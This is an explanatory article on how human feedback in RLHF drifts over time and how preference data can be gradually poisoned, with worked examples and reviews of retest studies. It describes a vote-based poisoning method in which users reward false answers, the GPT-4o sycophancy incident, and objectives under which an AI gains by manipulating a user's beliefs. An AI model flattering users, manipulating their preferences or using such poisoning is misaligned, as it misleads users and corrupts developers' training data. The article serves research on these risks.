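# Drift in Human Feedback and Gradual Poisoning of Preference Data

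## How human judgments become a training signal, and what can change in it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model, a program that generates text, so that its answers match what people judge to be good. Developers first train the model to predict text. They then ask people to judge some of its answers, record the judgments, and train the model further on these records, which are called preference data. Each record contains either a person's choice between two answers or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for a single answer.

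Developers collect preference data over months or years, from people who come and go, about answers that differ with every new version of the model. The judgments therefore change too. Much of this change is honest, because new users arrive, labelling contractors change staff, and opinions shift. Some of it may be deliberate, because anyone who can supply feedback can supply false feedback, gradually if necessary. The main difficulty is that a developer who gives recent feedback more weight to keep up with honest change also gives more weight to recent false feedback.

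### From a vote to a new model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Customers typed most of the prompts into a trial interface, the model generated several answers to each, and 40 contractors hired by OpenAI ranked the answers. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts how highly the contractors would rate that answer. The prediction is a single number, called the reward. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted the language model to produce answers with higher rewards.

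The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts, which is little human judgment relative to the behaviour it shaped. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labelers and researchers. They also note that developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons of answers from the current best model, training a new reward model, and adjusting the language model again.

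Votes from ordinary users can replace or supplement contractors' judgments. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in the company's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one, and the hearts cluster in emotional conversation, recommendations and personal writing. The researchers assembled a million examples, raised the share of hearts among them to 10%, and trained a classifier to predict whether an answer would get a heart. Across ten versions of the model, the classifier's average prediction on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Rare reactions can evidently still be used to predict future ones well, though they come only from the few users who give them.

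### The Bradley-Terry model and DPO

To turn choices into rewards, developers usually rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the chance that a person picks $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it. Training a reward model means choosing $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected.

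In the reinforcement-learning step, the developer maximizes the reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (normally the model as it stood before this step). That problem has an exact solution: the best model $\pi$ gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the solution round. If the reward fixes the best model, then a model implies a reward, namely $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so drops out of the gap. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that needs no separate reward model. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the language model in training, and let $s_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ measure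 how far training has raised the log-probability of an answer above its value in the reference model. The loss is the average, over all recorded choices, of

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\,]\big).$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that minimizes this loss, raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

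Neither loss accounts for when a comparison was made or who made it. Rafailov and colleagues assume a "static dataset of comparisons" drawn from one fixed distribution of preferences. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) argue that people's preferences change with new information, social influence and the make-up of the audience, and that standard methods treat these changes as label noise and give old records the same weight as new ones. Their remedy is to make the rewards in the Bradley-Terry model depend on time. Leaving out the rater matters just as much. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models rater by rater, says that pooling everyone's choices produces a reward model for the average rater, who may not resemble any actual rater.

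### Four parts of the feedback distribution

The feedback distribution of a period $t$ is the joint distribution of everything that goes into a record: the person $h$ who judges, the prompt $x$, the answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ on display, and the verdict $v$. By the ordinary rules of probability it is a product of four parts:

$$P_t(h,x,y_1,y_2,v) = \underbrace{P_t(h)}_{\text{who judges}}\;\underbrace{P_t(x\mid h)}_{\text{which prompts}}\;\underbrace{P_t(y_1,y_2\mid x,h)}_{\text{which answers}}\;\underbrace{P_t(v\mid h,x,y_1,y_2)}_{\text{the judgment}}.$$

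A thumbs vote rates one answer instead of comparing two. Different people control the different parts. The judges are either people a contractor hires or users who choose to vote. Users mostly choose the prompts. The answers come from whichever version of the model is in service, so every retraining changes them even if nothing else changes.

Composition drift is a change over time in who gives feedback, what they are asked to judge, or both, while each person's judgments stay the same. Preference drift is a change in the judgments themselves, so that the same people choose differently when given the same prompt and answers. Both kinds of drift can happen at once. This distinction roughly matches one in the study of concept drift, the general name for data whose distribution changes over time. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) separates a change in the inputs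 ("covariate drift"), such as a shop's customers getting older, from a change in how labels depend on inputs ("class drift"), such as a new tax law changing who counts as compliant.

The correspondence holds only if the person judging counts as one of the inputs, and most preference data leaves the person out. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for a variable that affects the judgment but isn't given to the reward model. The date can be hidden context too. Without the missing variable, the model learns an average over whoever happened to be judging. If those people are replaced by others, the relation between answers and votes changes in the data, even though each person still judges the same way.

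### A shift in which nobody changes their mind

Suppose a prompt has a short and a long answer. People in group A prefer the short answer 80% of the time, and people in group B prefer it 30% of the time. At first, 70% of the votes come from group A and 30% from group B, so the pooled preference for the short answer is $0.7 \times 80\% + 0.3 \times 30\% = 65\%$. Later, 30% come from group A and 70% from group B, so the pooled preference is $0.3 \times 80\% + 0.7 \times 30\% = 45\%$.

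The Bradley-Terry formula converts these percentages into reward gaps, and the exact solution of the reinforcement-learning problem converts the gaps into behaviour. The last row below assumes $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability.

| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Votes from group A / group B | 70% / 30% | 30% / 70% |
| Pooled preference for the short answer | 65% | 45% |
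| Reward of the short answer minus that of the long one | +0.62 | −0.20 |
| Short answers from the optimized model | 99.8% | 12% |

A 20-point fall in the votes has produced a fall of almost 88 points in what users get. This arithmetic is idealized, since a real network spreads what it learns over many prompts and training usually stops short of the optimum. With $\beta = 1$, the model would reproduce the 65% and the 45%. But in general, when the penalty is weak, optimization turns a modest majority into near-uniform behaviour, so a drift across 50% matters much more than its size suggests. In this example, the votes reach 50% when group A supplies 40% of them. A developer who pooled two equal batches from the two periods would get 55%, which matches neither period.

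Composition drift can also come from a change in which answers are compared. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Suppose 60 people in 100 rank a short answer first, a long one second and a rambling one third, while the other 40 rank the long one first, the rambling one second and the short one third. If the model generates only short and long answers, the short one wins 60% of its comparisons and gets the higher reward. If a new version also generates rambling answers, the short one still wins 60% on average, but the long one wins 40% against the short one and 100% against the rambling one, an average of 70%. The long answer now gets the higher reward, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

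The size of such effects depends on how far real groups differ. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used a public dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts had judged each comparison. On the 2,885 comparisons where the crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two pools chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. This is a single-author preprint, and the figure depends on how ties are handled. Counting every split pool as a tie gives 2.5% over the whole dataset. Both pools ranked the dataset's six models in the same order, but their disagreements could still affect training because a reward model learns from individual comparisons, not from the overall ranking. Jha did not train reward models to test this.

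### Noise and reweighting

Repeated tests of the same raters show that people are inconsistent, so not every change in the votes is drift. Some of the variation comes from sampling. If the true pooled preference is 65%, a batch of 100 votes will typically miss it by about 5 points, and a batch of 10,000 by about half a point. Some also comes from plain error. If a tenth of all votes accidentally go to the answer the rater didn't prefer, 65% becomes 62%, and collecting more votes won't correct it. Such accidents move a preference towards 50%, but they don't reverse the order of two answers unless they affect more than half of the votes.

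Drift shifts judgments in a consistent direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) illustrates this with raters' tiredness and distress. If these sway each rater independently and in different directions, their effect shrinks as the data grow. But if the same working conditions push most raters the same way for months, averaging does not remove the bias, and it becomes part of the reward. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but does not measure this bias in real preference data, though the statistical argument does not depend on such a measurement.

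A model's behaviour can also change when the developer alters how much each signal counts, even if the feedback distribution stays the same. Han and colleagues trained three models that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three had weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. In a live test, the model with 0.1 drew 9.7% more hearts than the one with 0. The model with 0.3 drew 28% more, but its measured helpfulness fell further. When pushed too far, the training produced sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

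OpenAI had a public accident of this kind in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, among other changes, and that together these had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The company began to roll the update back within days. Checking only the votes for a sudden change in users' tastes would not have revealed the cause, because the developer had changed the reward. But such a change stays separate from the votes for only one round. The reweighted model generates different answers, users vote on those, and the developer's change appears as composition drift in the next batch.

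### Abrupt, gradual and recurring change

Drifts also differ in how long they take. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, give each drift a starting point and an end point. In an abrupt drift the two coincide, as when a developer replaces one group of labelling contractors with another on a Monday.

Papers define "gradual" drift in different ways. Cerqueira and colleagues use the term for a transition in which an old and a new distribution coexist and the new one supplies more and more of the data. They call drift "incremental" when a single distribution changes continuously, and *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) makes the same distinction. Webb and colleagues define gradual drift by speed alone, as drift in which the distribution moves by no more than a set amount over any interval of a set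 length. Their definition is more useful for preference data that arrive in batches, because a developer watching for change will usually compare one batch with another. If group A's share of the votes falls from 70% to 30% in ten steps of 4 points, the pooled preference falls by 2 points a step, or 20 points in total. With 1,000 votes in a batch, the difference between two neighbouring batches is uncertain by about 2 points, so no single step stands out from the noise.

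Recurring change brings back an earlier distribution, sometimes on a fixed cycle. If group B consists of students, for example, the pooled preference may fall every autumn and recover every summer. A learner that discards old data will no longer have last autumn's votes when they become relevant again.

### Deliberate change

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. In preference data, the attacker is in effect one more group in the pool, supplying a share $\nu$ of the feedback in a period or on a topic. The feedback distribution is then a mixture of honest feedback, with weight $1-\nu$, and the attacker's feedback, with weight $\nu$. The attacker's access determines how much of a record they can control.

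An attacker who can write to the dataset, such as a corrupt labelling contractor or a contributor to a public collection, composes the prompt, the answers and the verdict in each record they add. Most research on poisoned preference data has assumed this kind of access. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only use the product and vote. This attacker chooses the prompt, but the model writes the answer and may never produce the falsehood the attacker wants to reward. The attacker therefore asks the model to flip a coin and reply with a true statement on heads and a false one on tails, then gives a thumbs-up whenever the false one appears. Near-even odds work well because the model generates the falsehood often enough for someone to reward it, but not so reliably that rewarding it can't make it more likely.

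Which of these openings exist depends on the design of the feedback system. For InstructGPT, customers supplied prompts and contractors judged the responses, and OpenAI accepted at most 200 prompts from one user account, about 0.6% of the reward model's training set. With a thumbs button in a chat window, the same user writes the prompt and rates the response.

There is no sharp line between an attacker and a user with strong opinions. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can gain by misreporting what they prefer. In the example of the rambling model, the 60 people who like short answers best lose out because the long answer wins so often against the rambling one. If they all voted for rambling over long, against their real opinion, the long answer's average would drop from 70% to 40%, and the short answer would come first again. Their votes would be false, but they would only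 be trying to get shorter answers.

Gradual poisoning adds false feedback over many periods, in steps small enough to pass as ordinary variation. It is hard to recognize because quite different causes can produce the same data. In the two-group example, the pooled preference for short answers can fall from 65% to 45% in at least three ways. The groups can swap their 70/30 shares of the votes. Group A's preference for short answers can decline from 80% to 51% while the shares stay at 70/30. Or newcomers who always vote for the long answer can come to cast 31% of the votes while both groups stay unchanged. With names and dates removed, the votes on that prompt are the same in all three cases.

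## How much real feedback changes, by person and by period

The most direct way to look for preference drift is to ask the same person to judge the same answers to the same prompt again, so that only the judgment can vary. Few researchers have done this with feedback on language models, and the most thorough retest described here used judgments about kidneys instead.

### The same choice, made again

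Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. People could complete up to five sessions of 60 choices, about 45 hours apart on average, and six of the choices came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the side of the screen each patient appeared on, to keep people from recognizing the repeats. They analysed the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

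On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. A person's usual answer is the patient they picked more often over the six to ten times the choice came up. Someone choosing by coin toss would depart from their usual answer about 34% to 38% of the time, because chance alone tends to produce a majority in so small a sample. The least stable choices were therefore a little over halfway from perfect consistency to guessing. People were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured one patient, and less consistent when the facts split evenly.

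*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a smaller retest with chatbot answers. Participants compared an answer that drew on stored facts about them with one that did not. Three days later, ten people judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They repeated 34 of the 46 choices where they had first called an answer "much better" and 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". The 68% would be uncertain by about 11 points either way if all 75 comparisons were independent, and the true uncertainty is larger because they came from only ten people. The gap of 15 points between strong and slight preferences has a standard error of 11 points, so it could be chance, but the researchers treated it as a reason to test their reward model on the strong preferences only.

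A third of votes failing to repeat looks much worse than a fifth of choices departing from the usual answer, but the two figures are compatible. Let $p$ be the chance that a person picks the answer they favour on any one occasion. If the favourite never changes and each choice is an independent draw, two choices agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

With $p = 0.8$ this comes to 68%. So a person who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, as people did on the hardest kidney choices, will fail to repeat a choice 32% of the time, as people did in the chatbot retest. The calculation is rough because some people are steadier than others, but the Bradley-Terry model makes the same prediction. If the reward gap stays fixed at 1.39, the better answer has an 80% chance of being chosen each time, and about a third of repeated votes should disagree. Neither the kidney result nor the chatbot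 retest is, on its own, evidence that anyone changed their mind.

People who are merely inconsistent should contradict themselves as often after ten minutes as after a week, so evidence of change has to come from comparing short intervals with long ones. Keswani and colleagues had the data for this comparison, with two repeats within every session and more across sessions, but the 6% to 20% range pools them all. They also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session and checked how often the models from two sessions predicted the same choice. Agreement fell as the interval between the sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. With so many pairs of sessions, this correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for under 2% of the variation in ranks.

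They also tested how instability affects a learner. For each person, they trained a small neural network with the Bradley-Terry loss and measured how often it mispredicted choices it had not seen. They split the participants at the median on two measures: how often people repeated their answers and how closely their session models agreed. The error rate was 16 points higher for the 153 people below the median on both measures than for the 147 above it on both. Some of that difference comes from how the groups were formed, since erratic choices are hard to predict.

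Keswani and colleagues trained a network on one session and tested it on the later ones, in batches of ten choices. In the least stable group, when the network was trained on session one, three or four, its error grew with the number of choices since training. When it was trained on session two, the growth just missed statistical significance. The growth was smaller in the other groups. Real preference drift would produce this pattern.

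Tired participants would also produce this rise in error. A network trained on session four has only session five left to predict, so the whole rise happened within one session, which lasted about 22 minutes on average. Flagging attention is a likelier explanation for that than a steady shift in moral views over 60 questions. Also training on the last session and predicting backwards could separate the two explanations. Error would grow with distance from the training session in both directions if people's views had shifted, whereas later choices that had only become noisier would be hard to predict from any session.

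### Chatbot answers scored twice

PRISM is a public dataset in which people scored chatbots' answers out of 100. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched it for pairs of near-identical items that one person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 pairs and kept the 44 in which the prompt, answer and chatbot were identical. The two scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

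The researchers read the 44 cases and sorted them by hand:

- They classed 25 as non-attitudes, in which the person had no preference and supplied a number because the task required one. The greeting is an example.
- They classed 14 as constructed preferences, which people assemble on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind. One person scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and at 54, perhaps finding it balanced the first time and evasive the second.
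- Four were measurement artifacts, such as a score of 47 for an answer that only repeated the prompt, which the same person elsewhere scored at 1.
- One was a genuine but unsettled preference, about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement.

The researchers selected the 44 cases because the scores disagreed, so one in 44 is not an estimate of how many judgments are genuine, and the cases don't show how often people score the same answer consistently. Their wider count, in which 136 of 683 similar pairs differed by 15 points or more, doesn't provide that rate either. In 70 of the 135 pairs with identical prompts, the answers were different, and a person may reasonably score different answers differently. Even among the 44, the listed criteria did not require the same preceding conversation, so somebody who gives "You're welcome!" 100 after good advice and 50 after poor advice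 may be scoring the advice.

The sorting also could not have identified a change of mind, because it had no category for one. A person who thought hard about political chatbots between two ratings and firmly changed position would have been classified as having a constructed or unsettled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their own judgment played a role. They decided whether a preference was plausible mainly from the content, so it is not very surprising that they classified all 18 cases with greetings and thanks as non-attitudes.

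In their second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were, and the results show that wording alone can change a score greatly. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the reworded version. A developer who rewrites the labelling questions between two periods could mistake a similar wording effect for drift.

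### Second thoughts after using an answer

People also learn more about an answer after they have rated it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that asks for a rating during a chatbot conversation and another later. Eight people used it for two weeks. BITE recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 received both ratings, 44 hours apart on average. Well over half of the 182 conversations concerned homework.

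Most revisions lowered the chatbot's ratings. Trust fell 32 times and rose 8 times, accuracy fell 20 times and rose 3 times, and clarity fell 29 times and never rose. Of the five dimensions, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). With five independent tests, the chance that at least one falls below 0.05 by luck is 23%. A split of 29 to 0 would be overwhelming evidence of a decline in clarity if the ratings were independent, but the reported p-value is 0.068, presumably because the test compared the eight people rather than individual ratings.

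The participants also may not have acted on the answers before they revised their ratings. The extension asked for the second rating when an email arrived that was on the same topic as the conversation and shared enough words with it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues note that such an email does not establish that the person acted on the answer. The follow-up also displayed the original exchange and asked whether the person would now rate it differently, which may itself invite revision. The chatbot retest avoided this by hiding the earlier choices.

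Interviews with the participants gave reasons for the changes in their judgments, which the other studies lack. One woman had confidently repeated a chatbot's description of a workplace policy to colleagues, then learned that the policy no longer existed. Another participant raised his ratings of relevance and accuracy after consulting several papers. A third said that the repeated surveys had made her notice how readily the chatbot agreed with her, so the surveys themselves seem to have changed her judgment.

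### Four causes and how to tell them apart

A person's judgment may change because they are tired, are learning the task, had no settled opinion, or have really changed their mind. These causes produce different patterns if the same person judges often enough.

| Cause | Pattern over repeated judgments | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Judgments get worse late in a session and recover after rest | Items with an obvious right answer, placed at random points in the session |
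| Learning the task | Judgments change early and then settle, and a break does not undo the change | The same early curve in each new person who joins |
| Unformed opinion | Judgments are as unstable after minutes as after weeks, and depend on wording | Repeats at short and long intervals, rewordings, and a "no preference" option |
| Change of mind | Judgments are steady before the change and steady after it, with a different answer | Several repeats on each side of the change, related items that move with it, and the person's own reason |

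Fatigue is easiest to demonstrate on tasks with a right answer, because a fall in accuracy there cannot be a change of taste. CIFAR-10H is a collection of people's labels for small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats and ships. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) identified nine of its annotators whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their sessions. All nine had passed the dataset's attention checks, which shows that the checks miss some declines. The nine were selected because their accuracy fell, so they don't show how common such declines are. The paper also cites a workshop in which 197 radiologists read breast scans. Specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning.

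Fatigue is harder to establish when opinions can legitimately differ. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They measured agreement between the students with a version of kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The time between the first and the last student's label for the same tweet predicted it best:

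| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

These figures compare different people, so they don't measure how one person changes. They don't look like a gradual drift in standards either. If each student's idea of "negative" had drifted, agreement should have been lower after most of a day than after half an hour, but it was the same. The largest drop, from 0.98 to 0.80, is between labels less than a minute apart and labels up to an hour apart. Three people labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other 901 times, so they were quite possibly working side by side. The labelling software hid their labels from one another, but they could have talked. Longer gaps also coincided with later batches. The students' labels were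 less than a day apart on average in the first two batches and more than 20 days apart in the last, so anything else that changed between March and May would look like an effect of the gap. Abdulmumin and colleagues mention end-of-term work as one possibility.

Abdulmumin and colleagues did find a sign of inattention in individual students. Over the batches, all three tended to repeat the same label more often, two of them markedly, and the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. The researchers interpret this as labelling on autopilot, but runs also get longer when one label becomes more common. If tweets arrived in random order, with labels in the same proportions as in the finished dataset, the average run would be about 1.6 labels. The later runs exceed this by little enough that a batch with more neutral tweets might explain much of the difference.

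Learning the task can look like fatigue. The students' median time per label fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. The largest gain in speed came between the first and second batches, while agreement held steady, which suggests practice more than carelessness. In the kidney study, the people who repeated their answers most reliably relied on fewer facts over the sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have been saving effort, in which case a developer would want their earlier, more careful choices, or that they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later choices a better guide. The choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and the researchers asked about strategy only once, after the fifth session, so they had no earlier answers for comparison.

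Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea that people answer questions without having an opinion to the political scientist Philip Converse. He reported in 1964 that when people were asked the same political questions again at a later date, many gave answers that were close to random. Ghafouri and colleagues add that offering "I don't know" as an option changes survey results considerably. Chatbot users can ignore a thumbs button, and most do. Contractors who compare two answers have to choose one unless the form lets them decline, so paid comparisons probably contain more unformed opinion than voluntary votes do, though none of these studies tested that.

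A real change of mind is the hardest of the four to establish, and even a clear case like the workplace policy is awkward. The woman presumably wanted accurate answers both before and after, and only her knowledge of the answer changed. This is still preference drift as defined here, because the same person now judges the same answer differently, and a developer should follow the later judgment. But a reward model that sees only the text learns that an answer once rated well is now rated badly, and cannot learn from this that people now care more about accuracy.

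Whether to give recent judgments more weight depends on why the judgments changed. It is sensible when people have changed their minds or have finished learning the task. When people have no settled opinion, it throws away data for no gain, and when they are tired, it can favour the worst judgments of the session.

### From one batch to the next

Developers seldom ask the same people again, so they see one batch of feedback after another. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 successive versions of the model behind its user-created AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger between January 2024 and September 2025. In each round, Meta collected new conversations and paid annotators to rank pairs of answers by how engaging they were. It then trained new reward models on the rankings and used those to train the next chat model.

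Almost every part of the feedback distribution changed over time. The first seven versions had only internal testers, and public users arrived with the launch in July 2024. The annotators' questions changed with user feedback, new features such as image generation, and the failures the developers wanted to fix. The answers came from a pool of models or from prompts that rewrote an existing answer. When selecting conversations, Meta removed near-duplicate prompts, limited each character to 3% of the conversations, and made sure that at least 10% were opening exchanges.

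Changes of this kind can shift the labels substantially even if every annotator's standards stay the same. Over the project, the model's rate of instruction violations fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. An annotator who flags violations by a constant standard would flag less than a quarter as many at the end as at the start. Meta also discarded some pairs according to how far the two answers differed in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to reward those features for their own sake. Tightening such a filter could suddenly remove an apparent preference for long answers from the data.

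Prompt selection also creates a feedback loop. Meta balanced its prompts by difficulty, which it measured with a reward score. A new reward model can rate the same prompts as harder or easier, and so change which ones annotators see in the next round.

A reward model may predict last spring's choices well and this autumn's badly because preferences have changed, because the answers are of a new kind, or because the annotators had different instructions. Giving the autumn annotators some of the spring pairs, with the spring instructions, helps separate these causes. If they choose as the spring annotators did, the answers or the instructions have changed. If they choose differently, the cause lies with the annotators, but they may be different people rather than people whose preferences have changed. Showing preference drift requires the same annotators to judge the same pairs in both seasons.

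Cleaning the data can also create an apparent change. In PluriHarms, people whose ratings were more consistent than the median rated prompts as more harmful by an average of 13 points out of 100. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher harm ratings may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A developer who started removing inconsistent raters in June would see harm ratings jump that month, although no rater had changed.

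Nie and colleagues tried to predict several signals from ordinary users, including love reactions, thumbs votes, written comments and whether the user continued chatting within ten minutes, but the data remained noisy despite extensive filtering. They kept only the predictions for continued chatting and a thumbs-up, and used them only to help select training examples. The annotators' rankings remained the main source of reward. Users may stop replying because they are bored or because they have reached their bus stop, and the mix of such reasons can shift with the season even if nobody likes the answers less.

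OpenAI gave users' votes a more direct role in the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The company traced the problem to changes in its training, including this new use of votes, not to a change in how users voted. Users may have favoured agreeable answers all along, with little effect on the model until the update gave their votes more influence.

A developer could test this explanation by training one model on older votes with the new reward weights and another on the latest votes with the old weights. If flattery appears only in the first model, the weights are responsible, and if it appears only in the second, the votes have changed. OpenAI's account supports the new weights as the cause, but it comes from the company's own investigation. Because OpenAI released several changes together, it could say only that the combination was probably to blame.

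### How much data a claim about preferences needs

Since a third of repeated votes can disagree when nobody has changed their mind, detecting real changes takes many repeated comparisons. Suppose again that people pick the answer they favour 80% of the time, and that a tenth of their preferences reverse between two periods. The two votes agree only 32% of the time when a preference has reversed, so overall agreement falls from 68% to 64.4%. For that drop to be twice its standard error, a developer would need about 1,400 comparisons repeated at a short interval and another 1,400 repeated across the two periods, even if every comparison were independent, whereas the chatbot retest had 75.

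Reversals are easier to detect if they all go the same way. When everyone starts out favouring the same answer and a tenth of them switch, that answer's share of the votes falls from 80% to 74%. About 400 votes in each period are enough to make the fall twice its standard error. This comparison works only if the same people vote in both periods or the developer has corrected for differences between the two groups. Otherwise, a change in the mix of voters can produce the same 6-point fall.

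Keeping the same people is difficult even over short periods. In the kidney study, 1,227 people passed the attention checks, 404 completed three sessions and 132 completed all five, although the five sessions took only about eight days on average. Those who stayed may well be more patient and consistent than those who left, so a retest can understate how much answers change across the whole group. The chatbot retest covered three days and the BITE study two weeks. Developers collect preference data over months or years, and none of these studies measured how much one person's judgments change over that long.

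## Training on preferences that change

Developers can't wait for years of repeated judgments before they train a model, so in every training run they have to decide how much weight to give old votes. Pooling all votes equally treats a judgment from two years ago as just as good a guide as one from last week. Favouring recent votes helps if people have changed their minds, and Keswani and colleagues found signs in their kidney study that some do. But it assumes that the newest preferences are the right ones to follow, which is not obvious.

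### Past, present, future or considered preferences

Suppose Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse if she ever asks it for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget the rule and order a burger. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use a case like this to separate the problem of learning what Alice wants from the problem of deciding which of her wishes to respect. The second problem would remain even if the assistant knew both her earlier and present wishes perfectly.

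Reinforcement learning normally assumes a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable $\theta$ for the person's state of mind, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the AI's actions can change $\theta$. If $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the AI's action, the total reward over $H$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

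This sum has no definite value until someone chooses which $\theta$ to evaluate it with. In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates this at −100, but a single exposure makes him a believer who rates it at +100. Three exposures are worth −300 by the original Bob's ratings, +100 if Bob rates each one as it happens, and +300 by the final Bob's ratings. A system that maximizes Bob's current ratings over three or more steps will therefore convert him.

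Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a fault in each:

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Pays the AI for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end, applied to everything before | Permits any manipulation that the person ends up approving of |
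| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the AI | Gives up any improvement the AI could bring, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, provided that they develop as they would without the AI | May allow the AI to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, one step ahead | Some influence pays off within one step, and the AI becomes less capable |
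| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct, such as considered preferences free of known biases | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have, none of which may rate the result worse than inaction | Inaction is often the only option that qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues argue that following a person's initial preferences is not a safe way to avoid manipulation, even though the AI then gains nothing from future approval. Their example is Derek, who longs to be a poet but would dislike the life. An assistant that maximizes his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even once he is unhappy. Similarly, if the assistant first meets another person, Bob, when he already believes in conspiracy theories, it will keep him a believer and convert him again if he ever stops.

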